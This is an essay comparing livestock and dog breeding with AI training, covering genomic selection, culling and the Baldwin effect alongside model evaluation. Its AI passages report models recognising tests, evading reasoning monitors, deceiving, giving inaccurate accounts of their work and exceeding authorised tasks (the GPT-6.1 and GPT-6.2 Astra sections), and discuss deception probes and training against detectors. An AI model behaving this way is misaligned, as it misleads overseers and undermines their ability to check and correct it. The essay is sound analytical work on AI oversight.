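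According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did not give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often. These findings probably miss some cases, because they rely largely on what a model writes down, and a model's output can depend on a cue that its written reasoning never mentions.

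In Falconer's terms, situations a model recognises as tests and situations it does not are two environments. If its behaviour in one is only weakly correlated with its behaviour in the other, a good test score is a poor guide to behaviour in use. Adding more tests does not help if they share the same recognisable features. Training on test failures can make the score an even poorer guide, since a model can improve its score either by behaving better everywhere or by behaving better only when it detects a test.

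Testing a model on real conversations is the nearest equivalent to a trial on a working farm. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the original answer and has a new model write its own. These conversations contain few signs of a test because they began as ordinary use. The method works best when only a written answer is needed. If a model can send emails or change files, developers must simulate the consequences, and flaws in the simulation can reveal that it is a test.

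## Selecting on DNA markers and training on a network's internals

Breeders can judge an animal from its DNA, without testing it in any environment. American dairy breeders have done this routinely since 2009. AI developers can do something loosely similar by reading the activity inside a network as well as its answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used these readings to choose training data, guide fine-tuning or calculate rewards.

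### From markers to a breeding value

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed the method that breeders now call genomic selection. It relies on markers, which are places in the DNA where animals of the same breed often differ. Most markers have no effect on the animal, but a marker close to a gene for milk yield tends to pass to offspring along with it. The method has five steps:

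1. Assemble a reference population, record the animals' traits and read their DNA at thousands of markers.
2. Estimate how much the trait changes with each copy of each marker variant.
3. Read the same markers in newborn calves and add up the estimated effects of the variants each calf carries.
4. Breed from the best calves as soon as they are old enough, before they have any record of their own.
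5. Add newly measured animals to the reference population and estimate the effects again.

In symbols:

Predicted breeding value = Σ wₘα̂ₘ

Here wₘ is the number of copies of the variant that the calf carries at marker m (0, 1 or 2), and α̂ₘ is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose the effects of three markers on annual milk yield are +60, −40 and +25 kilograms per copy, and two bull calves have the same parents:

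| | Copies at marker 1 (+60) | Copies at marker 2 (−40) | Copies at marker 3 (+25) | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 1 | 1 | 105 kg |
| Mother | 1 | 0 | 1 | 85 kg |
| First son | 2 | 0 | 1 | 145 kg |
| Second son | 1 | 1 | 2 | 70 kg |

A breeder with only a pedigree would predict 95 kilograms, the parents' average, for both sons, because full brothers have identical pedigrees. The markers show which random half of each parent's genes each son inherited, so the breeder can pick the better brother at birth.

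Real evaluations use many more markers. The first chip in wide use for American dairy cattle read 54,001, according to Wiggans and Carrillo. A breeder may therefore have to estimate more effects than there are animals with records. Meuwissen and colleagues simulated this problem with about 50,000 effects. Keeping only the largest estimates gave an accuracy of 0.32, because those estimates were too high. Estimating all the effects together, assuming the same variance for the effect of every stretch of DNA, gave 0.73. Bayesian methods, which allow some stretches to have much larger effects than others, reached 0.85.

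### Shorter generations and faster gain

Records from a bull's daughters still predict his genetic merit more accurately than his markers do. In *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment*, Obšteter, Jenko and Gorjanc (2021) consider a trait with a heritability of 0.25 and ten milk records per cow in each lactation. The accuracy is 0.98 for a bull with 100 measured daughters, and 0.76 for a bull with no daughters who is judged by markers, using a reference population of 10,000 cows.

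But the daughters' records take years to collect. Gain per year is the gain per generation divided by the generation interval, L:

Gain per year = i × r × σ_A / L

For the fathers of American Holstein bulls, the generation interval was about seven years before genomic selection and three after. Dividing each method's accuracy by its interval gives 0.14 for daughters' records and 0.25 for markers, so selection on markers would raise yield 1.8 times as fast if nothing else differed.

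Actual gains have been about this large. Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, cite increases of 50 to 100 per cent in dairy cattle's rate of improvement for most traits, and more for some traits with low heritability. Fertility is one of the traits that benefited most in the United States, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. Breeders estimate marker effects from the records of thousands of cows, which matters most for traits with low heritability, such as fertility.

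*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared French bulls born between 2005 and 2010, which breeders judged by their daughters' performance, with bulls born between 2012 and 2015, which breeders chose by genomic selection. The merit index in the table combines production, health and body traits. Inbreeding is the share of an animal's genome in which both copies come from the same ancestor.

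| | Montbéliarde | Normande | Holstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in merit index per year, before and after | 3.25 → 4.89 | 3.42 → 5.85 | 7.77 → 10.31 |
| Increase in yearly gain | 50% | 71% | 33% |
| Generation interval divided by | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Yearly rise in inbreeding, from pedigrees | 0.09 → 0.11 points | 0.06 → 0.19 points | 0.09 → 0.49 points |
| Yearly rise in inbreeding, from DNA | 0.17 → 0.08 points | 0.12 → 0.14 points | 0.08 → 0.55 points |

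In every breed, yearly gain rose by less than the shorter interval alone would have produced, so gain per generation fell by roughly a tenth in the two national breeds and a third in Holsteins. These figures are rough because the earlier group includes every bull that breeders tested, while the later group includes only those they marketed.

### Inbreeding in different breeds

Geneticists expected genomic selection to slow inbreeding. A breeder who relies on pedigrees and relatives' records tends to choose several brothers from the best family because their estimated breeding values are so similar, whereas markers can distinguish a good brother from a poor one. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* (Forutan, Ansari Mahyari and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this in a simulation. After 60 generations, inbreeding was 41 per cent under genomic selection and 55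 per cent under selection on pedigrees and records. But if genomic selection halves the generation interval, its 60 generations take only as long as 30 generations of the older method, which produced 25 per cent inbreeding. Genomic selection can therefore slow inbreeding per generation but speed it up per year.

Real Holsteins have become more inbred. Forutan and colleagues counted long stretches of DNA in which an animal's two copies were identical. They found an average of 57 per animal in North American Holsteins born in 1990 and 82 in those born in 2016. The increase over the last five years of the study period was almost double that of earlier five-year periods.

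In France, the rate of inbreeding in Holsteins, measured by pedigree, rose from 0.46 to 1.39 percentage points per generation. A population of about 36 animals mating at random would lose diversity at the new rate, compared with about 109 at the earlier one. Doublet and colleagues suggest that breeders used a few elite Holstein bulls too heavily. They found no clear change in Montbéliardes. In their summary they say the same of Normandes, although the pedigree rate for that breed roughly tripled. The rate measured from DNA, which shows what the animals actually inherited, hardly changed in Normandes.

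Results from other breeds also vary. Viana and colleagues cite a study of American Angus beef cattle in which inbreeding accumulated more slowly during 17 years of genomic selection, and another of Holsteins and Jerseys in which it rose by 1.2 to 2.1 points per generation. Breeders can limit the loss of genetic variation by choosing how many offspring each parent contributes, to balance gain against relatedness. Pocrnic, Obšteter and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of long-term trends in genetic mean and variance*, simulated 20 years of this practice in laying hens. It produced more gain per unit of genetic variation lost than selecting the top-ranked birds, and the predictions stayed accurate for longer.

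### How marker predictions lose accuracy

Estimates of marker effects go out of date. Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values*, reported that accuracy in commercial pigs fell by 0.13 from 0.69 for a growth trait and by 0.19 from 0.46 for a fitness trait. Generation 9 was the last one tested, and the reference data ran up to generation 4, 5, 6 or 7, so each decline took between one and four generations. In the longest comparison, from generation 5 to generation 9, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for growth and from 0.46 to 0.22 for fitness. Viana and colleagues correctly give the first two falls as 19 and 41 per cent, but wrongly say they took nine generations.

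The decline may be somewhat overstated, because the later pigs came from parents that breeders had already selected, which lowers measured accuracy. The amount of data also matters. Growth had a heritability of 0.21 and about 161,000 records, while the fitness trait, which was related to prolificacy, had a heritability of 0.06 and about 28,000 records. Hollifield and colleagues cite a much smaller decline in Holsteins, which have a very large reference population. The reliability of predictions (the square of their accuracy) two generations after the reference animals was 90 per cent of its value one generation after, so accuracy fell by only about 5 per cent.

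The decline occurs partly because the animals become less closely related to the reference population. Marker predictions rely partly on family resemblance, as Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011) explain for laying hens in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*. A calf shares half its DNA with each parent, a quarter with each grandparent and an eighth with each great-grandparent, so records on distant ancestors are less informative about it. When Hollifield and colleagues left the records of the pigs' parents out of the reference data, accuracy fell by about 0.11 on average for growth and 0.04 for the fitness trait.

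Recombination also separates markers from the genes they stand for. Over four generations, this matters mainly for distant markers, which affect a prediction because it spreads the effect of one gene over many markers along the chromosome. If recombination separates a gene from a distant marker 10 per cent of the time, their correlation falls to 0.9⁴, or about two-thirds, of its original strength after four generations. Neighbouring markers are separated only about once in 2,000 egg or sperm cells, because the pigs had 39,263 usable markers on a genome long enough for about 20 recombinations per cell.

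Selection weakens predictions even without recombination. In the three-marker example, breeders would soon have a herd in which every calf carried two copies at marker 1. Marker 1 would then no longer help rank the calves, and the ranking would depend on variants with smaller effects, which are harder to estimate. Selection also changes the quantities breeders are trying to predict. Hidalgo (2021) reports that over ten years in a pig population under genomic selection, heritability fell by about 25 per cent for fitness traits and 50 per cent for growth traits, and that genetic correlations between growth and fitness that were already negative became more negative.

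*Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* used a simulation to test how much the link between markers and genes matters. When the researchers gave a model the genes responsible for 80 per cent of the genetic variance and treated them separately in the calculation, its accuracy declined more slowly over five generations. Supplying genes responsible for only 5 per cent made no difference.

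Breeders deal with the decline by continuing to measure animals. Hamazaki, Tsuda and Iwata (2026), in *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, simulated a small crop-breeding programme. Gains levelled off if breeders kept using the original marker effects, but continued through the fourth generation if the effects were re-estimated after two generations.

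Selection on DNA markers can work with little measuring when the markers and genes are strongly correlated. In Viana and colleagues' simulation of seven rounds of selection in broilers, relying only on the original parents' records reduced the total gain by 9 per cent when the correlation was strong and by 55 per cent when it was weak. With strong correlation, measuring a random tenth of each generation instead of a fifth reduced the gain by only 1.6 per cent.

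### Reading a network's activations

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, or of the network's answer, from these activations. Researchers take answers labelled, for example, as honest or deceptive, record the activations for each, and estimate a weight for every activation. The probe's score for a new answer is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. A calf's predicted breeding value is calculated in the same way, and the labelled answers correspond to the reference population.

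Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built such a detector for Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on simple examples, such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or to lie, and tested it on more realistic ones, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading. The detector caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers. They did not consider this good enough for a robust defence against deception.

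### Data, steering and rewards

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used a model's activations to choose training data. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. The researchers measured how much further each training answer pointed along that vector than the model's own answer did. This let them predict, before fine-tuning, which data would strengthen the trait, and find some harmful examples that another language model had missed when filtering. After fine-tuning, the model's shift along a vector correlated with how strongly it displayed the trait (coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97).

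This is the closest AI equivalent of genomic selection, because the developer uses a reading to choose before the behaviour exists. However, Chen and colleagues predict how a set of data will affect a model, whereas a breeder predicts how a calf will perform.

Other experiments use internal readings to steer training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, identified directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removed them while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise cause emergent misalignment. This made misaligned answers about ten times rarer, and the models still learned the training task. The experiment that removed a misaligned character's directions throughout fine-tuning worked in a similar way. Breeders have no equivalent, because they cannot switch off one gene's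 influence on a herd while selecting for another.

Readings of a network's internals can also supply the reward in training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to find claims that a model had probably made up, and rewarded the model in RL for correcting or withdrawing them. They trained a version of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, that was 58 per cent less likely to make false claims than the original when the probes also ran alongside it, so the figure does not measure the effect of training alone. The trained model did as well as the original on standard tests.

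Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label the answers that a model learned from. Reinforcement learning produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training strongly penalised departures from the original model. A method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs kept deception below 25 per cent with detectors of realistic quality. In general, training on a detector's output can make the detector less informative, so a good reading is weaker evidence after such training than before it.

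OpenAI deliberately keeps a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, out of its rewards. It stated in September 2026 that automated graders do not see this text during reinforcement learning. Developers examine the text for much the same reason as they examine activations, to find out how a model reached its answer. Similarly, a breeder can record a trait but leave it out of the selection index, and the trait can still change as a correlated response. A model's written reasoning could also change when graders score only the answers, because the same weights produce both.

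### Where markers and probes differ

Markers and probes both predict by correlation, and their predictions can go out of date when the population or the network changes. In both cases, the remedy is to collect new measurements and estimate the weights again. Developers can do this faster than breeders, because running labelled texts through an updated model takes minutes or hours, while a generation of pigs takes a year or more.

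Breeders, however, can check their predictions against better measurements. A bull's daughters eventually produce milk, and their records show whether his markers predicted it correctly. Researchers who build a lie detector often rely on lies they told the model to write. If a model deceives someone in ordinary use, there may be no later record showing that it lied, so new labels may have the same limitations as the old ones.

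A probe's result also applies much more narrowly than a genotype. Breeders can read a calf's DNA once and use the result for its whole life, on any farm, although a marker's effect may differ between farms. A network's activations depend on the text it is processing, so a probe that finds nothing suspicious in a thousand conversations provides no direct measurement of the next one.

The most important difference is that an animal's genome does not adapt during its lifetime. A calf has the same markers at birth and at slaughter, whatever it learns and however breeders judge it. The relationship between markers and genes changes only from one generation to the next, so breeders have time to measure new animals. In a network, each training step can change both the activations that a probe reads and the behaviour it is supposed to detect. A developer who uses a probe as a reward therefore needs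 to check it repeatedly during a run, against evidence that was not used in the reward. The problem is smaller if the developer uses the probe only to filter data before training or to reject finished models, because no weights then change in response to its score.

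## Discarding failed animals and discarding failed training runs

Rejecting a finished model because it failed a test is the closest thing in AI development to culling, in which a farmer removes an animal from breeding because of a fault. Culling doesn't change the animal, but it improves the herd immediately. It improves the next generation only if the fault is heritable and the farmer notices it before the animal breeds.

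### What culling removes from a herd

Suppose the farmer with the imaginary dairy herd culls the worst tenth of each sex for milk yield. The remaining animals average 195 kilograms above the old mean, and with a heritability of 0.25 their offspring should average 49 kilograms above it. This is a ninth of the gain from breeding only the best tenth. Culling the worst tenth for fertility, which has a heritability of 0.04, would save the farmer the cost of feeding cows that don't conceive, but would raise the next generation's fertility by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

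Culling works even more slowly against a rare recessive fault, which appears only in animals with two faulty copies of a gene. If one copy in ten is faulty, 1,000 calves from random matings will include about 10 affected calves and 180 healthy carriers with one faulty copy. The affected calves have only 20 of the 200 faulty copies, so a farmer who culls every affected calf still leaves nine-tenths of the faulty copies in the herd.

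If q is the frequency of the faulty copy, culling all affected calves reduces it to q/(1 + q) in the next generation. The fraction of faulty copies that culling can reach equals q, so progress slows as the fault gets rarer:

| Generations of culling | Faulty copies | Affected calves | Healthy carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 10 | 5% | 1 in 400 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 1 in 3,600 | 3.3% |
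| 90 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

At four years per generation, 90 generations would take 360 years. A DNA test makes this much faster because it identifies the carriers. If farmers use only bulls without the faulty copy, no calf in the next generation is affected. The frequency of the faulty copy also halves every generation, falling below 1 per cent after four.

### Rejecting a run or training against the test

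A developer whose model fails a test can train it further, an option the farmer lacks. The extra training may remove the fault, or only the signs of it that the test detects.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that discarding models that fail a misalignment test is much safer than training models to pass it. He imagines a test that is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, gradient descent will probably turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones. If the developer instead runs the test only after training and discards the models that fail, the remaining models are a random sample of the models that pass, and Bayes' rule gives the chance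 that one of them is aligned.

In his analogy, two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and pays the first person who can, and that person probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so anyone can look up the translation before reaching him.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 training runs produce a misaligned model, and a detector flags 80 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of good ones. The table compares rejecting the flagged models with training against the detector first and then rejecting any models it still flags. This training makes no model better aligned, but it raises the pass rate to 90 per cent for misaligned models and 99 per cent for good ones. The last row shows rejection alone for a method that produces a misaligned model in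 95 per cent of runs.

| Method | Good models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged models | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 5% |
| Train against the detector, then reject | 79 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 19% |
| Reject flagged models, when 95% are misaligned | 4.5 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 81% |

MacDermott accepts that rejection does little when aligned models are very rare or the detector is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

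### What the calculation leaves out

The second row of the table depends on the assumption that training against the detector improves nothing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, disputes this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is misaligned are the odds before the test multiplied by the pass rate of misaligned models divided by that of aligned models. Training against a detector raises this ratio, but it could also lower the starting odds. In the example, training would have to cut the share of misaligned models from 20 per cent to less than about 6 per cent to beat rejection.

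According to the reply, such an improvement is plausible early in training, before a model's values have become hard to change and before it can fool the test. The reply also notes that the closeness of passing and failing models does not determine what gradient descent will do, since a small penalty may make no difference if the rest of the training objective already strongly favours one kind of model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a related post about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, likewise argues that training against proxies can help produce the desired behaviour. In the experiments with lie detectors, training produced honesty in some conditions and evasion in others, which supports both sides.

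The reply's calculation treats training runs as independent trials, an assumption one reader called very unrealistic in a comment. The same people, data and methods produce all the runs, so a failed run is evidence that the next one will fail too, and the more runs fail before one passes, the less the pass can be trusted. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its method goes wrong 20 per cent of the time or 95 per cent of the time. If the first run passes the detector, the chance that it is misaligned is 23 per cent. If one run fails before another passes, the chance that the passing run is misaligned is 43 per cent, and after two failures it is 63 per cent. A farmer has the same problem with a herd in which every animal carries the same fault, because there are no sound animals to breed from.

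MacDermott also acknowledges that developers use the results of earlier runs to choose their next training method, so they can gradually find methods that suit the test instead of methods that work. He says this has been much less of a problem in practice than training on the test. Farming shows that repeated rejection can produce evasion. For centuries, people weeding rice fields by hand pulled up the plants that looked least like rice. No individual plant changed to escape the weeders, but the plants they missed left seeds, and some barnyard grass now looks so much like young rice that weeders overlook it.

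### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that was due in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

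Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. This looks like a correlated response, since a model that persists through obstacles may also keep going when it should ask permission.

The previous model had set a fairly high standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed the better alignment to changes throughout training, from pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it had made that progress by correcting its training process.

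OpenAI culled GPT-6.1 in the breeder's sense only if it built no later model from its weights. A culled bull fathers no more calves, but a company can withhold a model from users and still start the next model from its weights, which could pass on the fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November but does not report whether it was built on GPT-6.1.

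The dates make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra was an entirely new model. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received access to it on 26 October, four weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems during the autumn. Since pretraining a flagship model from random weights usually takes months, GPT-6.2 probably shares a base with an earlier Astra model or came from a run that was already under way. If it shares GPT-6.1's base, OpenAI did not cull in the breeder's sense, because it withheld one version but corrected and continued the line.

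The new model still had a related fault. It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Because of these changes, Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He is right that the scores are weaker evidence than before, but they cannot show whether the model behaves worse in ordinary use.

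OpenAI also corrected another fault before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. This variant was tested without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology. After SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The correction took no more than two weeks, since SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. But OpenAI knew the earlier variant had failed this test, and the summary does not explain what OpenAI changed. A fresh set of requests would be a better check.

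### The price of a discarded run

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* assumes that a full training run costs 10 billion dollars and that a company might discard several before abandoning its approach. If 20 per cent of models are misaligned, the detector in the example passes 76 per cent of models, so a developer needs 1.3 runs on average to get a pass. If 95 per cent are misaligned, the developer needs 4.3 runs, and the model that passes is still probably misaligned.

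MacDermott suggests combining several detectors. With two equally good, independent detectors, the misaligned share in the 95 per cent case falls from 81 to 48 per cent, and with three it falls to 17 per cent. But the developer would then need about 23 runs, costing roughly 230 billion dollars, to find one that passed all three. The detectors would also probably not be independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the others.

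The company that pays for a training run usually also decides whether the model has failed. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but objects to leaving such a decision to a private company. Pausing a run costs less than discarding it because the investment is preserved, but a pause leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

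Developers can use less compute on rejected models by fine-tuning several versions of one pretrained base and discarding only the versions that fail. Random seeds alone can make these versions differ considerably, as the 100 copies of BERT did on unfamiliar questions. However, all the versions inherit any fault in the base. Suppose one base in ten has a fault that misaligns every version, and one fine-tuning run in nine goes wrong on a sound base, so that each source accounts for half of the 20 per cent of models that are misaligned. A developer who keeps fine-tuning the same base until a version passes the detector will get a misaligned model about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if every attempt starts from a new base.

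The failures are also evidence about the base. In this example, after three failures in a row, the base is about ten times as likely to be faulty as sound. If the developer abandons a base at that point, the misaligned share among accepted models falls to about 8 per cent, and the developer discards only about 6 bases in 100.

Cattle breeders used similar reasoning before they had DNA tests. To find out whether a healthy bull carried a recessive fault, they could mate him with cows known to carry it. If he was a carrier, each calf would have a one in four chance of being affected, so the chance that 11 calves would all be healthy was about 4 per cent.

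Testing checkpoints during a run also saves money, because the developer can stop before paying for the rest. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that early rejection is probably more reliable too, since a weaker model is less able to fool the test. But checkpoints from the same run share much of their training, so two neighbouring ones offer little variation to select from. The same post recommends using good tests on disposable runs to find which training methods produce misaligned models, then dropping those methods. A farmer can learn from a culled calf in the same way, because a recessive fault in the calf shows that both parents are carriers.

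## Breeding for trainability and pretraining for fine-tuning

A guide-dog school can judge its breeding only after people have raised and trained the puppies, whereas a recessive fault can show in an untrained calf. The school chooses which lines to breed from over generations, and within each dog's life people accustom it to humans and busy places and then teach it the job. The dog's offspring inherit none of this training.

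*Holding back the genes*, a review of research on dog behaviour, gives a heritability of 0.44 for success in guide-dog training and 0.46 for fear, a common reason for failure. Suppose half of all dogs pass, a dog passes if its underlying aptitude is above some level, and 0.44 is the heritability of that aptitude. Breeding only from dogs that pass would then raise the pass rate to about 64 per cent in one generation, with no change in the training.

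Part of this aptitude appears very early. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are wired to communicate with people, study shows* (2021) reports that Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old service-dog puppies that still lived with their littermates. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in how well the puppies followed a pointing hand and how much they attended to a human face. Other measures, such as the tendency to approach the experimenter, were less heritable, according to Axios' *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021).

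In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) object that the tests had no control conditions and so cannot show that the puppies are especially sensitive to human communication. A puppy might simply go towards whatever moved last. The objection matters less to a breeder, who can select on a heritable score that predicts good service dogs without knowing what produces the score.

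*Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, a study of puppies six to seven weeks old, concludes that dogs are genetically prepared to communicate with people by looking at them. But comparisons with earlier work suggest that genes alone are not enough even at this age, because puppies need close contact with humans before they look back and forth between a person and something they want.

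### Breed averages and individual dogs

MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2019), in *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour*, compared owners' questionnaire answers about more than 14,000 dogs with DNA from 5,697 others. Trainability meant attending to the owner, obeying simple commands, fetching, responding well to correction and ignoring distractions. Its heritability among breeds was 0.73, the highest figure they highlight. Heritability among breeds averaged 0.51 across 14 kinds of behaviour, compared with about 0.14 within breeds in earlier work on the same traits.

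Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, seem to contradict this. They surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, many of them mixed-breed, and sequenced the DNA of 2,155. Most behavioural traits had a heritability above 0.25, but breed explained only 9 per cent of the behavioural differences between individual dogs.

The two studies measured different things. MacLean and colleagues had no DNA from the dogs in the questionnaire, so they used the average genotype of each breed. Their figure measures how closely behaviour follows genetic similarity between breeds, not how well breed predicts the behaviour of one dog.

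Breeds can really differ in average trainability, yet breed can still be a poor predictor of how trainable an individual dog is. If breed explains 9 per cent of the variation in trainability, the standard deviation of breed averages is 0.3 times that of individual dogs. A dog from a breed whose average is one of these smaller standard deviations above the mean would be more trainable than a random dog about 59 per cent of the time. The average of 25 dogs from that breed would be higher than the average of 25 random dogs about 86 per cent of the time.

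Morrill and colleagues could detect breed tendencies in the ancestry of mixed-breed dogs. Their results therefore don't prove that breeds hardly differ in inherited behaviour, although *Natural Born Detourers* reports that many readers took them that way. Morrill and colleagues propose that most of these behaviours evolved over thousands of years before modern breeds existed. *You talkin’ to me?* (Dobos and Pongrácz, 2024) reports that breeds developed to work with people learn more effectively from a human demonstrator than breeds developed to work independently. If so, selection changed how well the dogs learn as well as what they do untaught.

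Most working-dog programmes select within a single breed, so they depend on differences between individual dogs, which Morrill's study found to be large and partly heritable.

### How learning can guide selection

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that abilities animals at first have to learn can become innate over generations, even though what they learn is not inherited. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this effect in a simulated population of 1,000 individuals, each with a small neural network.

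Each network had 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was useful. One gene controlled each connection. Form 1 of the gene fixed the connection correctly, form 0 fixed it wrongly, and form ? left it to learning. At the start, half of the genes were ?, a quarter were 1, and a quarter were 0.

An individual learned by trying random settings for its ? connections, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the right combination. An individual with one or more 0s could never succeed. About three of the first 1,000 individuals would have no 0s, and each of those would have roughly an 18 per cent chance of finding the right combination.

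Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the rule for reproduction. Individuals who never found the answer had a fitness of 1, and individuals born with it had 20. Anyone who found it on guess g had:

Fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

The average fitness of individuals with no wrong connections follows from this rule:

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
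|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 19.8 |
| 0 | Born correct | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1, and selection would have no differences to act on until chance produced the whole arrangement at once. Learning makes fitness rise gradually toward the full arrangement, because an individual with more correct genes finds the answer sooner and leaves more offspring. The offspring inherit the parents' genes, including every ?, and have to guess again.

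Hinton and Nowlan's population never solved the problem without learning. With learning, the wrong genes quickly disappeared, but many ? genes remained, because an individual that needs about eight guesses to set three connections does almost as well as one that needs none (last two rows of the table).

Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To test for the full Baldwin effect, they reran it, continuing each run until every individual had the same genes. In one run, the whole population had the learnable allele (?) for one connection by generation 91, so without mutation that connection could never become innate. The fully innate solution took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimate that without learning it would do so in about 9 runs in 100 million.

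They also found that 1,000 guesses was too many, because easier learning makes individuals with good and mediocre genes perform alike. The chance of reaching the innate solution was highest with about 256 guesses. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same effect in pattern-recognition networks. Genetic change was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slower with none or too much.

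### Scoring a starting point after training

When a dog-training school breeds from the dogs that pass, it selects them by their performance after learning, as Hinton and Nowlan's program did. This favours puppies that respond well to training, whatever they can do beforehand. Ordinary pretraining does not directly optimise for this, because its loss does not depend on how well the model performs after fine-tuning. A model that predicts text well usually fine-tunes well too, but this is a by-product of pretraining.

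Meta-learning methods do score the starting point by its results after training. The best known is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. For each of many tasks, the program takes a trial training step from the shared starting weights θ:

θᵢ = θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the error on task i, ∇ is its slope and η is the learning rate. The program then measures the error at the trained weights θᵢ and calculates how that error would change if the starting weights θ changed. It adjusts θ to reduce the total error across tasks and discards the trained copies.

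An example with a single weight shows how MAML differs from pretraining. Suppose task A has an error of ½θ², so its best weight is 0, and task B has an error of 4.5(θ − 10)², so its best weight is 10. Training on both tasks together would settle at 9, the weight with the lowest total error, whereas MAML with a learning rate of 0.1 would settle at 1.
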